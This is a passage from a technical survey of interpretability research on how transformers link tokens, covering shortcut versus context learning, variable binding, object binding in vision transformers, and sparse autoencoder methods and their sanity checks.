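When the share of ambiguous tokens, $\varepsilon$, is 10%, a model can reach 95% accuracy without context, and using context can gain the other 5 points. With no ambiguous tokens, the models never learned to use context. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, they memorized almost all the unambiguous tokens. At 10%, they tended to memorize the frequent ones and use context for the rare ones, and at 50% they used context for all of them.

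This last result differs from Li and Webb's, where models with large vocabularies compared tokens even at full bias. Anand and colleagues mostly used vocabularies of 10,000 tokens, so vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation. Checking whether two tokens are identical may be easier to learn than working out a part of speech from word order.

They also reset all embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps to keep the models from storing the answer there. The models then learned to use context and were almost perfect even on tokens they had never seen. A probe found no information about part of speech in the models' embeddings. When the resets stopped partway through training, the models could memorize frequent tokens and still use context for rare ones.

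### Rival rules for the same sentences

Training sentences can also fit two rules equally well. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a model can move the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark", where the first rule correctly starts the question with "Will" but the second starts it with "Can".

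*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) finds that the mix of sentences in the training data influences which rule a model learns. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The keys that the guard lost are here", make the model more likely to learn the rule based on grammatical structure, while simpler sentences that add clauses at the end favour the rule based on word order. If the sentences have too little structural variety, the model memorizes particular patterns and learns neither rule reliably.

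Training data can make the structural rule more likely, but chance also affects which rule a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on the same data mix with 80 different random seeds. When 90% of the data favoured the structural rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different answers, but some scored 0%.

### Learning to follow variables

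Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a 12-layer transformer as it learned to read short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, after which the model must give the value of one variable. If the assignments include "k = 4", "m = k" and "r = m", then r is three steps from its value, 4. Other assignments are distractors.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Main strategy |
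|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Output some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56% | Output the digit from line 1 or 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% at the end | Follow the assignments |

The middle strategy works surprisingly often because long chains of assignments tend to start near the top of the program. In early experiments with simpler programs, models solved the whole task with such shortcuts. The later training data therefore had more long chains and enough distractors that the shortcuts no longer sufficed. All six runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

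Activation patching showed that the trained model follows a chain by moving the digit from one right-hand side to the next, mainly through heads in layers 6 to 9, and then to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 8 takes part in two steps.

The model still uses the old shortcut alongside this mechanism. If the answer is on line 1, the model usually moves the digit directly to the last token in an early layer. Accuracy on these programs drops sharply if they are much shorter or longer than the ones in training. When the answer is on a later line, the model can handle programs of 2 to 25 lines. It can also follow chains of 13 steps, although the chains in training had no more than four.

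The patching results don't fully explain this success. In four-step programs, the researchers could not trace the digit past the second assignment. A model that follows one step per layer also could not get through 13 steps in layers 6 to 9. Nor does the model seem to store a full list of values. At the end of each line, the best probe recovered the values of only 31% of the assigned variables.

### Matching by position or by content

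A model can compute a link from context and still rely on a pattern that holds only in its training data. *Seeing to Generalize* trained a small transformer on lists of up to eight coloured shapes. A second list pairs each shape with an item, and the model has to find the item for a particular shape, such as the red one. The text-only model used each shape's position in the first list, which worked perfectly for up to eight shapes but poorly on longer lists.

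The researchers then trained the model on pictures of the shapes. A shape's location in a picture is unrelated to the answer, so counting positions no longer helped. After this training, the model matched colours and shapes by content, including when it was given text again.

| Training | Accuracy on longer text lists |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with meaningless tokens between pairs | 57.5% |
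| Text and images | 69.5% |
| Text and images, then meaningless tokens | 83.6% |

Training with meaningless tokens tests whether the model only needed practice with longer inputs, since an image takes up many positions. It helped, but less than training with images did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images because, according to the paper's appendix, the image-trained models had already trained with meaningless tokens and on an extra task, naming the shape for a given colour. That task could itself encourage a model to match by content.

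Pretrained models show a similar but smaller difference. The ratio of content-based to positional matching was 1.82 in Qwen3 8B and 2.46 in its image-trained version. In the two older Qwen generations, the ratio was only 0.06 and 0.12 higher in the image-trained versions. It was above 1 in all the text-only versions, so even those did not depend mainly on position.

The amount of training data can also change the strategy. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) analyses a simple attention layer mathematically. The layer learns to attend by position below a certain amount of data, and by content above it. The more the task depends on position, the more data the layer needs before it switches to content.

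### Patches of the same object

Vision transformers face a similar problem. They divide an image into small square patches and treat each as a token, so an object usually covers many tokens. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the hidden states of two patches show that they belong to the same object. They compared several probes, including these two:

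$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w^\top x + w^\top y + b), \qquad p_{\text{quadratic}} = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two hidden states, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the scores, while the quadratic probe multiplies the two hidden states together, much as an attention score does. Suppose patches of one object have the code 1 and patches of another have −1. Two patches of the same object add up to 2 or −2, and patches of different objects add up to 0, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. The product does separate them, because it is 1 for the same object and −1 for different objects.

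In DINOv2-Large, a vision model, the quadratic probe clearly did better than the linear one from the middle layers on. It reached 90.2% accuracy at layer 18 of 24, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different" and 77.2% for a threshold on the distance between the patches' embeddings. It also beat probes that first assign each patch to an object or a class and then compare the results.

The best accuracy depended on what the model had learned to do:

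| Model | Training task | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | Name the main object | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

MAE does slightly worse than the distance threshold, so a transformer's architecture alone doesn't produce a strong same-object signal. These models were also trained on different collections of images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the training task.

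Li and colleagues prove that attention can't distinguish identical patches unless their position vectors differ. When a picture contains two identical cars, the input embeddings must therefore supply the position information that later layers use to separate them. Towards the end of the network, the probe increasingly classifies the two cars as one object, and position becomes harder to read.

To see whether DINOv2-Large uses the signal, they took the part of the hidden state that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches at layer 18. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the model did worse on its own training task. They don't take this as proof that object binding improves performance, because the probe may not cleanly separate binding from a patch's other features.

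## Sorting learned features by where they arise

The studies discussed so far started from a link that researchers already had in mind, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead split hidden states into features without labels, and researchers then try to find out what each feature responds to and which part of the network produced it.

### How an autoencoder learns its features

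An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For the hidden state $h$ at one position, they compute

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has one entry for each feature and many more entries than $h$, but the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. A feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. A common training objective is

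$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes activity. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

Suppose a hidden state is (1.2, 1.6) and the features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two reconstruct it exactly with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, for a penalty of $2.8\lambda$. The third reconstructs it alone with strength 2, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If this combination is common, having a feature for it lowers the average penalty. Training therefore favours directions that reconstruct frequent hidden states with a low penalty, whether or not the model uses those directions.

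### Matching a feature with its predecessors

One way to find where a feature arises is to compare its encoder direction with the input embeddings. If the direction has a large dot product with the embedding of "keys", for example, the feature probably responds to that token. Another way is to compare the feature with features from other parts of the network, as Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) do in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*.

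Laptev and colleagues used separate SAEs for a layer's input, its attention output, its MLP output and its final output, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. For a feature in the layer's output with direction $f$, they compute

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \big(f \cdot d_k^{(P)}\big)$$

where $d_k^{(P)}$ are the decoder directions at place $P$, all scaled to length one. The score is the cosine similarity with the best match there.

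| Match in the layer's input | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Carried over and changed by that component |
| Low | High | Created by that component |
| Low | Low | Unclear |

In their main example, they trace a feature for particle physics in layer 24 back through the network. At layer 7 they reach feature 16335, labeled "technical terminologies related to particle physics measurements". Its best match in the MLP output, a feature for datasets and classification, scores 0.82. Its best match in the previous layer, a feature for the detection of dark matter, scores only 0.30. After layer 7, the previous-layer scores are high again until layer 17, where a feature for gauge bosons scores 0.79 with an MLP feature for gauge theories and 0.48 with the previous layer.

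Laptev and colleagues interpret both cases as existing features that the MLP changed. However, when they build such graphs to steer the model, they cut the graphs wherever the previous-layer score falls below 0.5. Both features would count as new under that cutoff. The scores thus support a large contribution from the MLP, but whether a feature counts as changed or created depends on the threshold.

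Even a cosine similarity of 0.30 is far above chance. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the best match among 16,000 random directions would usually be below 0.1. But every feature has a best match, even if it is a poor one. The physics chain, for example, goes back to a layer 0 feature labelled as neglect or care in family relationships.

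### What similar directions say about causes

Cosine similarity compares fixed directions without using any text. To see whether matched features are also active together, Laptev and colleagues took tokens from web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. They sorted each active feature by which of its matches were also active. The largest group, "From nowhere", contained features with no active match. The same feature could fall into different groups in different contexts, so an origin describes a particular occurrence of a feature.

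Few features in Gemma had an active match in the attention output. The researchers suspect that their own attention SAEs were poorly trained, because attention matches were common in a Llama model with a different set of SAEs. The share of features assigned to attention can therefore depend on the SAEs as much as on the model.

They then removed a feature's match from the hidden state and checked whether the feature disappeared. Removing the best match worked much more often than removing a random one of the five best, so similarity helps to find causes. When a feature had active matches in several places, they usually had to remove all of them to make it disappear. Some features stayed active even then, so the method had missed a cause.

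Successful removal also doesn't show what caused the matched feature. If an MLP writes a new direction in response to information that an attention head copied, matching attributes the feature only to the MLP. Adding up ablation effects can have the same problem. An MLP's output direction may not resemble its input, so a chain of similar directions can break where a link between tokens enters.

### How much the token explains by itself

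Many features can be explained without any link between tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), Dooms and Wilhelm point out that common tokens and short phrases appear in an SAE's training data far more often than any particular long-range relation, so the SAE learns many features for them. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in one set of medium-sized SAEs for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

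Their remedy is to give the decoder a table with one vector for each token $t$:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Each entry in the table starts as the hidden state the model produces when it reads only a start marker and the entry's token. Training then adjusts the table along with the features, which no longer have to encode the token's identity. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) reaches the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features.

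The hidden state stays close to the token's own vector even in deep layers. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the hidden state at the end of each of 38,000 prompts with the vector that each token in the vocabulary produces by itself. In every model and layer they tested, the closest match was the last token's own vector, or that of a near-identical token, more than 20% of the time. This was true even for Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

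To measure how much of the starting vector the trained table keeps, they project each trained entry onto it:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{W_{\text{start}}(t)\cdot W_{\text{lookup}}(t)}{\lVert W_{\text{start}}(t)\rVert^2}$$

This coefficient settles near 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and near 0.5 in the later ones. In the larger Pythia 1.4B, it falls from 0.45 to 0.4. The token's influence therefore declines only slowly with depth. The coefficient is not a share of explained variance, so 0.5 doesn't mean the token accounts for half of the hidden state.

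In layer 8 of GPT-2, a single token was enough to activate 76% of the features in an ordinary SAE. The other 24% needed context. With the lookup table, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token. The ones that remained include:

- a feature for the second piece of a word
- a feature that is active only if the current token appeared earlier in the text
- a feature for full names of famous people, especially politicians
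- a feature for direct objects, with examples such as "keep your lenses fresh"

Dooms and Wilhelm picked many of their examples by hand, but they also scored 20 features from each SAE without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Adding the table to a top-$k$ SAE raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning).

A feature that responds to a single token may come from an MLP rather than the input embedding, since several MLPs have processed the token by layer 8 and can write directions that the embedding lacks. A feature can also need context without representing a link between two particular words, as a feature for film plots does. The 24% is therefore an upper limit on the share of features that represent links. It applies only to this SAE, because larger SAEs split tokens more finely, which changes the proportions.

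### Features in the output of attention

Attention outputs are a more direct place to look for links, because they contain what heads have brought from other positions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer. Across several models they repeatedly found three families of features:

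- Induction features predict a particular next token because the current one preceded it earlier in the text.
- Local context features describe the immediate surroundings, for example that the current sentence is a question.
- High-level context features describe the topic, for example that the text is about pets.

One induction feature in a two-layer model predicts "board". If "blackboard" has already appeared, the feature becomes active when "black" appears again. In a test on a million tokens, it missed 68 cases that fit a simple handwritten rule for this pattern, often because the context more strongly favored a different continuation. Hundreds of similar features predict other tokens.

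Because the heads' outputs stay in separate blocks, a feature's direction also shows which heads write it. If $d_k$ is the block for head $k$, that head's share is

$$\frac{\lVert d_k\rVert}{\sum_m \lVert d_m\rVert}$$

In GPT-2, the heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly wrote features for single tokens and pairs of tokens, and those in layers 4 to 9 wrote more abstract ones. Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

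Researchers can also split a feature's activation into contributions from each earlier position. This shows which earlier token the feature depends on, but it takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the attention head attended to that token.

### Describing features by rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, include the attention weights in the explanation. For an output feature with encoder direction $u$, they calculate two scores from the input features' directions $d$:

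$$\text{value score}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attention score}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$$

The value score shows whether copying feature $k$ activates the output feature. The attention score shows whether a position with feature $q$ attends to a position with feature $k$. It uses the same products as QK attribution, but is meant to give a general rule rather than explain one prompt.

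If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature in GPT-2's first layer activates at "then" when "If" came earlier. "If" has the highest value score, 0.139, and "then" has the highest attention score with it, 0.132. In this layer the input features correspond to tokens, so the rule follows from token affinities.

An absence rule arises when attention goes to another token instead. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but "twitter" suppresses it. Suppose "com" can attend only to a start marker with a score of 0 and a value of 0 for the feature, to "://" with a score of 2 and a value of 1, and to "twitter" with a score of 3 and a value of −0.5.

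| Earlier tokens | Weight on "://" | Weight on "twitter" | Total for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker and "://" | 0.88 | – | 0.88 |
| The same plus "twitter" | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.09 |

A list of the texts that activate the feature most would show only web addresses, and a reader would probably overlook that none of them mention Twitter. Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules. For example, one feature activates more strongly the more often "games" appears.

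About 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well, though the fit gets worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy, because it only required separating a feature's strongest examples from texts where it was inactive. Absence rules are common, but Friedman and colleagues give inconsistent figures, reporting them for over a quarter of features in one place, over a third in another and a majority elsewhere. When they added the token that should be absent to texts, the feature's activity fell, and more copies reduced it further.

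### Features that direct attention

Some features may matter mainly because they change where later heads attend. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for such features in the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They pass each feature's decoder direction through the query and key matrices of the next layer, then calculate how much attention the feature would give to every other feature in the SAE.

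A feature is a "query specialist" if ten other features would receive more than 95% of its attention in at least one head. It is a "key hub" if the ten features that attend to it most would give it more than 25% of their attention on average. To test these labels, Liu and Deng removed features from real texts and compared the effect with that of removing an unspecialized feature of the same strength at the same position. The median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for query specialists and 9 to 37 times as large for key hubs.

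They also checked whether each feature corresponds to a readable group of tokens by comparing its directions with the input embeddings and the output matrix. To pass, a feature's ten best-matching output tokens had to be similar in spelling and meaning. In Gemma, about a quarter of the features passed on average, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama, features matched input tokens in the early layers and output tokens in the late ones.

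In most layers of Gemma, features that match no readable token tend to interact more strongly with attention than features that do. But the two groups overlap considerably, and in Llama's early layers the features that match tokens interact more. A feature that makes a verb's position attend to its subject could easily match no token, because no particular word expresses that role. A feature for texts about pets could also match none, so failing this test doesn't make a feature uninterpretable. The calculation also lets each feature attend to any feature in the dictionary, whereas a real attention head can attend only to positions in one text.

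### The random-transformer objection

Researchers often judge SAEs by how easy their features are to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs need a trained model to produce interpretable features. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. One version kept the trained embeddings.

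A language model described each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for features from the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored near chance.

A transformer with random weights still gives the same token similar vectors in different texts, even though it hasn't learned that verbs have subjects. That may be enough for an SAE to find features for particular tokens, and such features are easy to describe. High interpretability therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned to compute. For a similar reason, an untrained recurrent layer had earlier accounted for most of ELMo's apparent gain in grammar over its embeddings.

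The same paper contains part of the reply. For each feature, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activity spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature active only on "keys" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Training therefore produces features that go beyond single tokens, and the usual scores don't detect them. Entropy isn't enough by itself either, because it was also high in the control with changing embeddings, where the features were close to uninterpretable.

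The overlap also depends on the model. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower. The paper also cites earlier work in which SAEs clearly distinguished trained networks from random ones, on one-layer models and on chess games.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the model. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder, and in a third they let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

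| Measure | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Another test used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE could therefore easily miss a rare link between two words.

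Matching across SAEs is less vulnerable to this objection than interpretability scores are. Two independent sets of random directions would almost never produce a match of 0.82. SAEs that started from the same random directions and barely changed during training could produce one, but then matching features should have the same number, and in the physics example feature 16335 matches feature 6110.

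Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, respond more generally to the negative results, arguing that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but remain useful for discovering unknown ones. Their argument supports using SAEs to find candidate links and other methods to confirm them. Korznikov and colleagues recommend their restricted SAEs as a routine comparison, and Heap and colleagues recommend random models, but neither control is specific to links. To test a link, researchers could keep a feature's own token and change only the word it supposedly depends on, as Busigin and Pinter did with "po" + "or" and "err" + "or".

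### Features that span two positions

An ordinary SAE reads one position at a time, so each feature's value applies to a single position. The feature for "board" has the same meaning wherever the earlier "blackboard" appeared. The hidden state could record the earlier position in a code for relations, but a list of active features does not show which two positions are linked.

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described a method that includes both ends, the multitoken transcoder. An encoder computes a feature's activation $a_j$ at each source position $j$. The feature then moves to position $i$ through a fixed mixture of the model's attention heads:

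$$g_i = \sum_{j \le i}\Big(\sum_h \ell_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\Big)\, a_j$$

The loading $\ell_h$ determines how much the feature uses head $h$, and an extra pattern lets the feature stay where it is. A decoder turns $g_i$ into an output at the destination. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has strength 2 at "keys", and two heads attend from "cabinet" to "keys" with weights of 0.6 and 0.1. With loadings of 1 and 0.5, the feature arrives at "cabinet" with strength $(0.6 + 0.05)\cdot 2 = 1.3$. A researcher can see both where the feature started and where it arrived.

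Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Features for induction relied mainly on the known induction heads. Another feature attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Some features used information only from their own position, even when the transcoder had to predict only the attention output, so not everything in that output comes from another token.

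When the researchers restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that models often spread one attention operation over several heads. The results are preliminary, and the researchers ask readers to treat them like a short talk at a lab meeting.

The transcoder takes its attention weights from the model, so it cannot be used to explain them. A separate attempt to reconstruct the weights from pairs of query and key features was only partly successful. About 1,000 features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, which was still inaccurate.

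He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the whole attention layer with thousands of small units that learn their own attention patterns. Each unit reads one direction and writes one direction:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_O$$

In Pythia 160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and only 64 of these units are active at any position. One unit handles induction for the word "you". Its queries mostly contain the current token, such as "thank", and its keys combine "the current token is *you*" with "the previous token was *thank*". The unit specifies which two positions it connects and what it copies between them. In the original model, two heads shared this operation almost equally, and about 25% of all units were spread over several heads.

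Several units can also compute one link together. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, three units bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

The units were about as interpretable as SAE features, but this comparison used the kind of automatic score that random transformers can match. Groups of units share query and key weights, so the units are not fully independent. Because He and colleagues replace one layer at a time, a link that develops over several layers is still hard to follow. Their early attempts to find units that shape the queries or keys of later units, as a previous-token head does for an induction head, failed.
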